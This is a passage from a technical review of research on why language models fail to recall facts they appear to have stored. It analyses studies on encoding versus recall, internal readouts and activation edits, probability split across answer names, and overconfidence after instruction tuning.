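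Switching off reasoning doesn't rule out guessing, since a model can pick a plausible name in one step. Testing models on facts that postdate their training would check for guessing more directly, because any correct answer would have to come from the passage. WikiProfile contains at least one recent event, the December 2024 loan of a fossil called Apex to the American Museum of Natural History, but the paper doesn't analyze such cases separately.

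Guessing would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Even if 10 of the 95 percentage points that GPT-5 scores on encoding came from lucky guesses, and it directly recalled none of those facts, 24% of all facts would still be stored but not directly recalled, instead of 34%.

A model can also finish a passage because it has memorised the words. The researchers accept this and call their approach "encoding-via-memorization". A memorised sentence does show that the information is in the weights, but a model that can only recite the sentence may need more training, not just a better prompt, before it can use the fact elsewhere.

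### Rare facts

Earlier work mostly attributed poor performance on obscure facts to limits on how much models can store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most viewed fifth. In the table, direct recall is a percentage of encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded: popular | Encoded: rare | Direct recall: popular | Direct recall: rare |
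|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1 | 65.4 | 56.5 | 32.5 |

For GPT-5, the gap between popular and rare facts is 8 points in encoding and 25 in recall. The researchers infer that the leading models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. For Gemma 3 27B, the gaps are 23 and 24 points, so in smaller models, a large part of the problem is still that rare facts aren't stored.

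The counting rule exaggerates this contrast as well. If a model passes each test 94% of the time for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, again independently, encoding falls only from 99.6% to 97.8%, while recall falls from 78% to 52%. A modest drop in accuracy on single questions produces a recall gap like GPT-5's and almost no encoding gap. Guessing from the passage would also hide a difference in storage. A model that had stored 80% of the rare facts and could guess half of the others would appear to encode 90%.

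These objections don't overturn the finding that rare facts are harder to recall, but it's less certain that storage contributes almost nothing to the difficulty.

### Questions asked backwards

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. WikiProfile shows the same pattern with natural text. GPT-5 answers the direct questions correctly for 83% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. All 13 models do worse on the reverse questions, though the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash is only 1.5 points.

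Selecting encoded facts might favour the direct questions, because the encoding tasks have the same answers as those questions. But the difference remained when the researchers repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people and places.

The gap between direct and reverse questions mostly disappears in multiple choice. GPT-5 passes 86% of direct and 91% of reverse questions, and nine of the 13 models do better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer.

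However, as in the example of Margaret Ellery and her novel, a link in one direction would be enough to choose the right option. When Oasis is among the options, the model can use a link from the band to the club to check the match, even if its weights hold no link from the club to the band. In that case, the failure on the open question is a recall failure under the paper's definition, but it also results from a gap in what the model stored.

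The wrong options can make reverse questions easier, too. In a question about which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, one option is Friends Again, which anyone can rule out from the question alone. The wrong options in the matching direct question include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who also helped form Love and Money, so ruling them out takes some knowledge of the band.

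### How much reasoning recovers

Reasoning let the models trained to reason before answering recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. GPT-5 recalled 64% of these facts and Gemini 3 Pro 58%. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, gained less. GPT-4.1 recalled about a third and Gemma 3 27B about a fifth.

Such a gain is a path effect. It is stronger evidence that the model has stored the fact than the model's ability to finish a passage, because the model receives no extra text from outside.

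These rates count gains from reasoning but not losses, because a fact counts as known overall if the model knows it in either condition. The researchers note that some facts become unknown with reasoning. A few of the gains are also due to chance. A question passes if the model answers it correctly in at least five of eight samples, so one that the model answers correctly half the time has a 36% chance of passing on any one attempt. Some facts that narrowly failed would therefore pass on a second attempt without reasoning, and repeating that condition would show how many.

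Among facts that were not encoded, reasoning made only about 5 to 20% known. The researchers argue from this contrast that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts and does less to help them infer missing ones. Gemini 3 Pro's comparison group has only about 40 facts. GPT-5-mini's has over 350, which makes its comparison more reliable, and reasoning recovered 52% of its encoded facts and 19% of the others. But for about three quarters of the encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall, it fails in only one direction, so reasoning has to correct only that one. When facts are not encoded, models presumably fail more of the four questions, which leaves reasoning more to correct.

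The paper also reports that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest, which is true when the gain is measured in percentage points. GPT-5 gains 26 points on rare facts and 16 on popular ones. But without reasoning it fails to recall more of the rare facts, and reasoning recovers a smaller share of those failures, 56% compared with 72% for popular facts. For direct and reverse questions, the shares are almost the same, at 71% and 73%.

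## Correct answers readable inside the model but not selected

Calderon and colleagues studied only written answers, so they could show that a model had failed to recall a fact but not where in the computation it went wrong. Ruscio and Thompson looked inside open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters at the point where each picks the first token of its answer. When a model picked wrongly, the right token often scored higher than similar wrong answers in the middle layers. Raising the right token's score to a typical level put it first in 83 to 92% of cases, though most of the finished answers were still wrong. Because this edit uses the right answer, it can't show that the model had stored that answer. Questions that a model answers correctly in one wording but not in another provide better evidence.

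### Reading a token and writing it

Eight models each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Each question followed three solved examples, because without them several models wrote other text before the answer. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 28%.

In this experiment, the gold token is the first token of the gold answer. A model "writes" the gold token if that token has the highest output logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Otherwise, the question counts as a failure. Each model had between 358 and 426 failures.

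A reader is any method of scoring tokens from a hidden state. At each layer between 40% and 90% of the way through the network, the reader scores the gold token and a set of decoys, which are first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a capital, the decoys come from other capitals, so a reader can't succeed just by detecting that the answer is a capital. The gold token counts as readable if its highest score across these layers exceeds every decoy's highest score.

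Ruscio and Thompson used three readers: the logit lens, a tuned reader much like the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, and a probe. They trained the probe to match hidden states with the embeddings of right answers, using a separate pool of 1,500 PopQA questions. As a control, they trained a second probe the same way, except that a randomly chosen candidate was marked as the right answer to each question. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each reader finds the gold token, for six of the eight models.

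| Model | Logit lens | Tuned reader | Probe | Shuffled-label probe | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 42.5 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 40.2 | 29.3 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

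The logit lens recovers the correct answer from the model's internal states in 23 to 42% of failures, but all three readout methods recover it in only 10 to 16%. The probe trained on shuffled labels cannot learn which answers are right, yet it still recovers the correct token in 10 to 15% of failures, so some of the other methods' successes must also be due to chance.

Luck doesn't explain all the correct answers that the readers find when the model fails. The properly trained probe beats the shuffled one by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. If the three readers succeeded independently in Llama-3.1-8B, all three would find the correct answer in 4.6% of failures (0.360 × 0.425 × 0.302), but they do so in 13.4%. Part of that overlap could still come from a shared bias towards common answers, since a reader biased towards "United" will succeed whenever the answer is the United States.

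A gold token can be readable without ranking above the token that the model ends up choosing. If a model answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state, "Olympia" could still lead every other capital in the middle layers while trailing "Seattle" in every layer. "Seattle" would not be one of the decoys, because it is not the capital of anything.

A model can fail to select the correct answer even when it has the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies tasks in which the prompt determines the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe recovered the correct answer from its hidden states with high accuracy. For facts learned in training, researchers cannot check the prompt to confirm that the model had the answer.

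### What a token needs in order to win

The right answer can lose because its own logit is low or because a rival's is high. Of the two factors in a logit, the length of the token's output vector and how far the hidden state extends in its direction, Ruscio and Thompson call the second the token's support. For the gold token a and the leading wrong token b,

margin = length of a × support of a − length of b × support of b

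The model writes *a* only if the margin is positive. The lengths of the output vectors matter because tokens with equal support can have different logits. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that in an early checkpoint of OLMo-1B, output vectors get longer as tokens become more frequent, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of text, and shorter again for the most frequent tokens.

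The main experiment edits the hidden state just before the output map. It adds whatever amount of the gold token's direction brings that token's support to a target T:

new hidden state = old hidden state + (T − support of a) × direction of a

T is the gold token's median support on questions the same model answers correctly. The edit tests what would happen if the right answer had that much support on a question the model gets wrong.

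Adding to one token's direction also raises every token whose direction partly overlaps with it. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, then

new support of b = old support of b + c × (T − old support of a)

Suppose all the vectors have length 1, so support and logit are equal. The gold token has a support of 8, T is 12 and c is 0.3. The table shows two possible rivals.

| Token | Before the edit | After the edit |
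|---|---|---|
| Gold token | 8 | 12 |
| Weaker alternative | 10 | 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 11.2 |
| Stronger alternative | 11 | 11 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.2 |

The edit would raise the gold token's score to 10.8, above the weaker alternative at 10.0 but below the stronger one at 11.0. The excess is an alternative's lead over the gold token after the edit, here −0.8 for the weaker alternative and 0.2 for the stronger one. If the excess is positive, typical support for the right answer isn't enough, and the alternative's score would have to be lowered as well.

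### Most first tokens recover, most answers do not

Results in the next table are percentages of each model's failures. The random edit moves the hidden state just as far in a random direction. "Alternative reset" leaves the gold token alone and sets the leading wrong token's support to the level that leading wrong tokens typically have when the model succeeds. In the last column, the model writes the rest of the answer itself after the edit to the first token.

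| Model | Gold token first after edit | Random edit | Alternative reset | Full answer correct after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 33.9 |

Resetting the leading alternative corrects only 3 to 8% of failures on PopQA. This is a little surprising, because *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) describes a class of errors in which the subject is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. If a single strong wrong answer were the usual problem on PopQA, weakening it should correct more failures. However, several wrong answers may rank above the right one, and this edit affects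 only the first.

The excess was positive for 7 to 16% of failures, and none of those recovered. At most four failures per model stayed wrong despite an excess of zero or less. This accuracy follows from the algebra rather than from an empirical finding about language models. The formula computes the edit's exact effect on the two tokens, so only a tie or a third token can make the prediction wrong.

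The share of failures that the edit recovers depends on T and on the model. In Mistral-7B, the share was 72% when Ruscio and Thompson set T at the lower quartile of successful answers instead of the median, and 96% at the upper quartile. They repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models, where the edit recovered the first token in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters, 75% at 4 billion and 85% at 14 billion. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the excess was positive for half of the failures.

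The full answer was correct in only 30 to 38% of cases, and a few of those answers were already correct without the edit. They were counted as failures because they start differently from the gold answer, for example with an accepted nickname. The published counts imply that such answers make up 2 to 5% of failures, so the edit itself accounts for roughly 30 percentage points.

In the invented case of Margaret Ellery, the model finished the answer correctly 90% of the time after the right first name. Here the comparable rate is at most 35 to 45%, which is the last column divided by the share of first tokens that recovered. Some PopQA answers, such as a sport or a country, may be a single token, and the edit then supplies the whole answer, so longer answers must be completed correctly less often than the average.

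One reason is that a first token seldom identifies an answer. The right "John" can lead to the wrong John, and in some of the incorrect answers the recovered token also began another name in the dataset. The model may also have stored too little to finish the name. Resetting the rival as well as raising the gold token doesn't help much here. In Llama-3.1-8B it increased the share of right first tokens from 85% to 91%, while the share of right answers went from 38% to 37%. (Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a different paper that is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supply the first token as text instead.)

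### What the first version got wrong

An earlier version of the paper gave a different account of some of these models. A language model normalises its last hidden state, rescaling it to a standard size, before applying the output map. The software that Ruscio and Thompson used returned a state that was already normalised, and their code normalised it again. They later found that the top token from the resulting logits matched the model's own top token 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction.

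The distortion was worst in Qwen2.5-3B, with 16% agreement. The first version reported that raising the right answer's support almost never changed this model's choice. It also divided the models into those with too little support for the right answer and those with too much for the wrong one. In the current version, the edit recovers 91% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, about the same as in the other models, and each question's excess is used instead of the division between models. The normalisation may not explain the whole reversal, because the prompts and the set of failures also changed.

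The paper also fixed other problems. The old program for marking answers accepted an empty answer as a match. The old patching experiments added up the contributions of separate components without rerunning the network, and the paper has withdrawn the conclusion drawn from them, that the decisive computation happens in the late layers.

### An edit that is told the answer

A recovery rate of 83 to 92% does not mean that the model knew the answer in that share of failures. The edit pushes the hidden state towards a token chosen by someone who knows the right answer. The same push aimed at "Tacoma" would probably make the model write "Tacoma". Ruscio and Thompson say that the edit uses information the model did not express.

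The random edit is a weak check on whether recovery reflects stored knowledge. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given token's direction. Moving the state by 4 units would then change the correct token's support by only about 0.06, so unsurprisingly almost no answers recover. Aiming the edit at a wrong answer of the same type would be a more informative check. If such edits made wrong answers come first as often as right ones do, the recovery rate would not be evidence of stored knowledge.

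Comparing readable and unreadable failures supports the same conclusion. If the edit were releasing answers that the model had nearly written, it should work best on the readable failures. Each failure that was readable by the logit lens was paired with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In all eight models, the readable failures recovered less often (75 to 87%) than the unreadable ones (83 to 97%). The gap ranged from 7 to 16 points and was clearly distinguishable from zero in five models.

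So the edit works very well on failures where the logit lens finds no trace of a preference for the right answer. This doesn't mean that readable answers are further from selection, however, because the design of the edit could produce the gap. With vectors of length 1, the formulas above give

new margin = old margin + (1 − c) × (T − old support of a)

The edit adds more to a gold token that starts with less support. With T at 12 and c at 0.3 as before, if the gold token is at 8 and its rival at 11, the edit adds 2.8 and the gold token still loses by 0.2. If they are at 6 and 9, the gold token also trails by 3, but the edit adds 4.2 and it wins by 1.2. Readable failures needed smaller edits to reach T in every model. In the Qwen3 models, the gold tokens in readable failures started with 0.7 to 1.7 units more support than those in the unreadable failures they were paired with.

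Ruscio and Thompson tested whether later layers use what a reader finds. At the layer where the logit lens read the gold token most strongly, they removed the part of the hidden state that pointed in that token's direction. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, whereas removing an equal amount in a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. This shows that later layers did not fully restore what was removed, but it does not prove that they use it, because anything removed from the residual stream midway will be missing at the end unless a later layer puts it back.

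### A head start for common tokens

A wrong token may also outrank the correct one for reasons unrelated to the question. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) treats a prediction as the product of a part that depends on the context and a part that does not, and argues that the second part should reflect each token's frequency in text. Models seem to learn something like this. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a fixed vector, which models such as GPT-2 add just before the output map, shifts their predictions according to word frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a token's average probability can be read from a direction shared by all the output vectors.

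To see whether this harms recall, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final hidden states over all 500 questions and split each logit in two:

logit = token vector · average state + token vector · (actual state − average state)

The first term is a baseline that is the same for every question. It favoured the wrong token over the gold token in 67 to 82% of failures, by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits depending on the model. The baseline correlated with log token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57. Averaging over ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the questions gave similar results.

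Some of this imbalance would appear even if frequency did no harm. The wrong token is selected for having the highest total, and tokens with high totals tend to have high baselines. The gold token is the dataset's correct answer, regardless of its total. The effect of removing the bias is a better indication of harm.

Removing the part of the hidden state that lies along the frequency direction did shift the models towards rarer tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B, the margin improved by about one logit more than under a random change of the same size. But the gold token came first in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for the random change. In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction did no better than chance. The advantage of frequent tokens may decide a few cases where the scores are close, but most correct answers score too far below the top token for it to matter.

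### The same question in another wording

The transfers do not give the model the answer. Ruscio and Thompson put each question in four slightly different formats. One labels the parts "Question" and "Answer" and includes an instruction to be brief, another uses "Q" and "A", a third has only the label "Answer" after the question, and the last ends with "The answer is". Among 500 questions per model, they found 18 to 45 cases where one format produced the right answer and another led to the wrong first token.

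For each case, they ran the successful format and saved the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. They then put this state into the run with the failing format and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they did the same with a state from a successful run on a different question. They also replaced only the MLP outputs, or only the attention outputs, in the last quarter of the layers. The table gives the percentage of failing prompts for which the gold token ranked first after the replacement.

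| Model | Cases | State from same question | State from another question | Late MLP outputs, same question | Late attention outputs, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 83.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 88.9 | 2.2 | 64.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 55.6 | 5.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 |
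| Mistral-7B | 34 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 35.3 |

Across all eight models, a state from the same question restored the gold token in 56 to 89% of cases, while a state from another question restored it in 0 to 12%. For the Qwen3 models, with 60 cases each, the corresponding ranges were 67 to 90% and 0 to 23%.

This is stronger evidence than the edit because the transferred state came entirely from the model's own weights and a prompt that does not contain the answer. The researchers used the gold answer only to identify which runs had succeeded. Strictly speaking, the model's correct answer in the first format, before any transfer, is the sign that it has stored the fact. The transfer adds a rough location for the failure. In most cases the last quarter of the network could still produce the right token from a good state, even with the failing prompt in context, so the state that reached it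 in the original run must have lacked enough support for the answer.

The results don't locate the source any more precisely. Replacing the outputs of a block of middle layers restored the gold token in 39 to 74% of cases, and replacing those of early layers restored it in 21 to 45%. Late MLP outputs from the same question restored it clearly more often than those from another question in every model, but late attention outputs did so in only two. In some Llama models and in Mistral, attention outputs from an unrelated question restored the gold token in about a third of cases, almost as often as those from the same question. Late attention in those failing runs may have been suppressing the right answer, so that almost any replacement helped. This need not conflict with Geva and colleagues' finding that attention extracts the answer, since extraction may have happened before the last quarter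 of the layers.

Lucky guesses are a bigger worry. Suppose a model doesn't know which sport an obscure athlete played, and guesses football in one format and basketball in another. If football is right, the experiment includes the case, and the transferred state carries the guess. A state from another question would not reveal the problem, because it usually carries a different answer. Using only questions whose answers are hard to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would reduce the risk. Patching between two sampled answers to the same prompt would remove the difference in wording.

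A real difference in accuracy between formats may partly reflect knowledge stored separately for each task, rather than only a failure of recall. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that a model depends on for one fact in one type of task, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that task by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%. They also followed OLMo-3-7B through training. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model could already retrieve a fact in one task but still could not retrieve it in another by the point expected if both tasks drew on a single store.

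Ruscio and Thompson varied only the layout of open questions, a much smaller change than going from an open question to multiple choice. Still, the weights may hold a fact in a form that only some prompts reach, in which case it is hard to distinguish a gap in storage from a failure of recall. The transfers also do not cover most errors. The 18 to 45 cases are 4 to 9% of the questions in the search, while the models got the first token wrong on more than 70%. If a question fails in all four formats, there is no successful state to transfer.

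## Probability on the right answer when the output is wrong

Ruscio and Thompson scored a single first token for each right answer. But many answers have several accepted names with different openings, so the probability of the right answer may be split among several tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all these openings. In models trained to follow instructions, openings of the right answer held at least a fifth of the probability in 16 to 47% of wrong answers. They conclude that models often know the answer and still get it wrong. Most of these cases are weak evidence for that, because other names share the same openings. Better evidence comes from questions that a model gets right after one prompt but not another, as in Ruscio and Thompson's work.

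### Adding up the names of an answer

The commitment step is the position at which a model begins the answer itself. In a full sentence it may come after "The capital of France is". When an instruction-tuned model gives a short answer, it is normally the first token. At that step, the probability mass on a concept c is

mass(c) = Σ P(v), summed over all tokens v in S

where S is the set of first tokens of every accepted name for c. A program builds S from the dataset's list of accepted names, usually 5 to 20 per question. It writes each name as listed, in lower case and capitalised, with and without a leading space, and keeps the first token of each version. S typically ends up with 12 to 20 tokens.

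In the paper's example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

| First token | Answer it counts towards | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | a wrong one | 0.312 |
| Saint | the right one | 0.244 |
| C | the right one | 0.131 |
| St | the right one | 0.115 |

With a few minor variants, the right answer has a mass of 0.501. But greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it picks "Mos".

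*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests. A model splits probability among words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", so the right option can receive a lower probability than a wrong one because some of its share goes to synonyms that are not among the options.

The measure can overstate the cathedral's probability because the sum includes all of the probability of the token "C", which can also begin thousands of other names.

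### How often the right answer has a fifth of the probability

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and nine base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Each model used greedy decoding to answer 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A wrong answer is a commitment failure if the right concept had a mass of at least 0.2. The failure is strict if the model's first token was also outside S, as "Mos" was.

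The table covers six of the instruction-tuned models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of questions answered incorrectly among those where the right concept had a mass of at least 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, % of errors | Strict cases, % of errors | Wrong despite a mass of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16 | 2.9 | 69% |
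| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32 | 6.0 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41 | 6.0 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16 | 3.3 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33 | 8.8 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47 | 10.2 | 38% |

Commitment failures make up a growing share of errors as models get larger, even with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.2. A high rate doesn't require instruction tuning, since the two largest base models had rates of 40% and 42%.

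The paper's inference that larger models "misfire more often on what they know" is true of the number of cases but not of the rate. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put a probability of at least 0.2 on the right concept for 1,821 questions, compared with 655 for the smallest Qwen, but the larger model failed on a smaller share of its questions.

### A right first token is not a right answer

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token belonged to the right answer and the error came later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Smith, though the model may have favored Levine from the start. The paper acknowledges that the probability mass can't distinguish between the two names. "The" is even less informative as a first token, because it is included in S whenever an accepted name begins with it. It was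 among the most likely first tokens for the two smallest Qwen models.

Published figures for Qwen3.5-9B show how many failures must be of this kind.

| Mass on the right concept | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 252 | 190 | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 212 | 125 | 59% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 203 | 90 | 44% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 840 | 262 | 31% |

The top band contains 262 of the model's 667 commitment failures. When the right answer has a total probability of 0.8, a rival token has at most 0.2, so it can be the most likely token only if the right answer's probability is split among at least five tokens. Practically all of these answers must therefore have started with an accepted first token.

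Some of the outputs marked wrong may be correct. The grader marks an answer wrong if it fails a substring match against the accepted names. If the list includes only "King George the Sixth", then "King George VI" fails, and the model will have assigned high probability to the right concept because it was giving the right answer.

Results from the largest models are consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-70B, 83% of the answers that went wrong after a right first token also had a second token that matched an accepted name. They make up about 30% of all the model's errors. The paper's examples are "George Washington Carver" for George Washington and "New York Times" for New York. But if the grader looks for an accepted name inside the model's answer, as grading programs usually do, it would mark both correct. The actual cases must therefore be of some other kind, and someone would have to read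 the answers to find out how many are right.

Grading errors could also produce part of the trend with model size. Suppose a grader wrongly fails one in five correct answers. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions right, 2 of the 92 answers marked wrong would actually be correct, or about 2%. If a model gets 55 right, 11 of the 56 answers marked wrong would be correct, or about 20%.

The models' low accuracy is another reason to check the prompts and the grading. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.7%. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model three worked examples and counted only questions that it answered correctly six times out of six. The model still passed on 66% of TriviaQA and 31% of Natural Questions, which would average 48% in an even mix. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because *HACK* removed questions with long answers and the experiment that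 produced the 31.7% may not have used an even mix. But if the format of the answers lowered that score, it would have added errors in which the model had the right answer.

Evidence from longer answers is inconclusive because the paper reports conflicting results. For 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, one passage gives an average probability mass of 0.77 on the right concept at the commitment step of wrong answers. An appendix on the same kind of test describes the mass in wrong answers as near zero throughout.

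### Split probability or a stronger rival

The strict cases rule out a shared opening for the chosen token, but not for tokens like "C" that add to the right answer's total. For Qwen3.5-9B, Yeom and colleagues compared 128 strict cases with 840 correct answers, all with a mass of at least 0.2. The right answer's most probable token averaged 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.78 in the correct answers. In their main text, they explain this difference as the same amount of probability spread over more names.

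An appendix corrects this explanation. The total mass also differed, averaging about 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.79 in the correct answers, although the two groups shared a minimum. In both groups, nearly all the mass was on one token. Some of the difference follows from the definition of a strict case, because a token that loses to another can't have a probability above 0.5, while a winning token's probability can be as high as 1.

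Two ratios separate the possible causes of a strict case:

- concentration = probability of the right answer's top token ÷ total mass on the right answer
- rival strength = probability of the wrong token chosen ÷ total mass on the right answer

Saint Basil's Cathedral has a concentration of 0.49 and a rival strength of 0.62, so its probability is split among names that together are more probable than the rival. When concentration is near 1 and rival strength is above 1, nearly all of the right answer's probability is on one opening, and the rival is still more probable. The table gives the medians for strict cases in the largest models and the share of those cases that a decoder recovered by pooling related tokens among the top 50.

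| Model | Concentration | Rival strength | Recovered by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.8% |

A median rival strength above 1 means that in most strict cases, the wrong token has more probability than all names of the right answer combined. The cathedral example is therefore unusual. Pooling corrected about 4 of 1,659 errors in the tuned Llama model and about 2 of 1,908 in the tuned Qwen model.

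*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting an answer's probability across several names can't change which option wins when the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. In the tuned Qwen model, a typical strict case has about 0.57 on the wrong token and 0.35 on the right answer. The remaining 0.08 is smaller than the gap of 0.22, so the wrong token would still win even if every remaining token were an unlisted name for the right answer.

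A probability of 0.35 on the right answer, or the average of 0.26 in Qwen3.5-9B, is far above chance if the question has thousands of possible answers. The weights then probably contain some link between the question and the right name. But they give a wrong name more probability, which is different from clearly favouring the right answer that decoding then fails to output. If the question has only four plausible answers, 0.26 could be a guess.

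### Confidence after instruction tuning

In strict cases, the average probability of the wrong token rises with model size among instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. Among base models it stays close to 0.3. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning sharpens the distribution, and more so in larger models.

The Llama comparison is more reliable than the Qwen comparison because it has 44 to 210 strict cases per base model. The Qwen base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters often begin with a blank line instead of an answer, which leaves only 9 to 34 strict cases each. The largest Qwen model also belongs to an older generation than the others. Without it, the rise among tuned Qwen models is from 0.31 to 0.44.

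However, greedy decoding picks the top token whether it leads by 1 point or by 50, so sharpening doesn't cause an error unless it also changes the order of the tokens. Qwen2.5-72B had 119 strict cases before tuning and 114 after, and Llama-3.1-70B had 210 before and 170 after. These counts suggest that tuning mostly left the errors as they were and made the models more confident in them.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence of this overconfidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models of all sizes tested were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but many instruction-tuned models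 were overconfident. This test uses all questions, so it doesn't depend on how anyone selects failures.

It also narrows down which part of the tuning is responsible. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, a version trained only to imitate example responses remained fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between responses was clearly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence on them would improve its predictions of text. Training on text therefore pushes a model towards calibration, whereas training on preferences or rewards does not.

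### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, took a different approach to finding errors that are not due to missing knowledge. Instead of reading probabilities for the right answer, they first checked that the model could produce it. An error had to pass three tests:

1. After three worked examples, the model gives the gold answer six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
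2. The same question follows a short preamble and one worked example, and the greedy answer is now wrong.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

In one preamble, someone struggling with a big school project asks for help. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test. Alice, "the smarter of the two", asks the questions and Bob answers.

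The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, or how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in samples of equal size.

In base and tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, the preambles produced errors on roughly 2 to 20% of the questions that the models could answer. Between 10 and 40% of these errors were above the threshold. After the school-project preamble, about a fifth of base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

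To check that the confident errors were not random, Simhi and colleagues took the questions that produced one with either preamble and calculated the share that did so with both. With confidence measured by first-token probability, this overlap was 18 to 36%, compared with 3 to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least confident errors also overlapped more than expected by chance, at 10 to 29%, so only part of the consistency is specific to confident errors.

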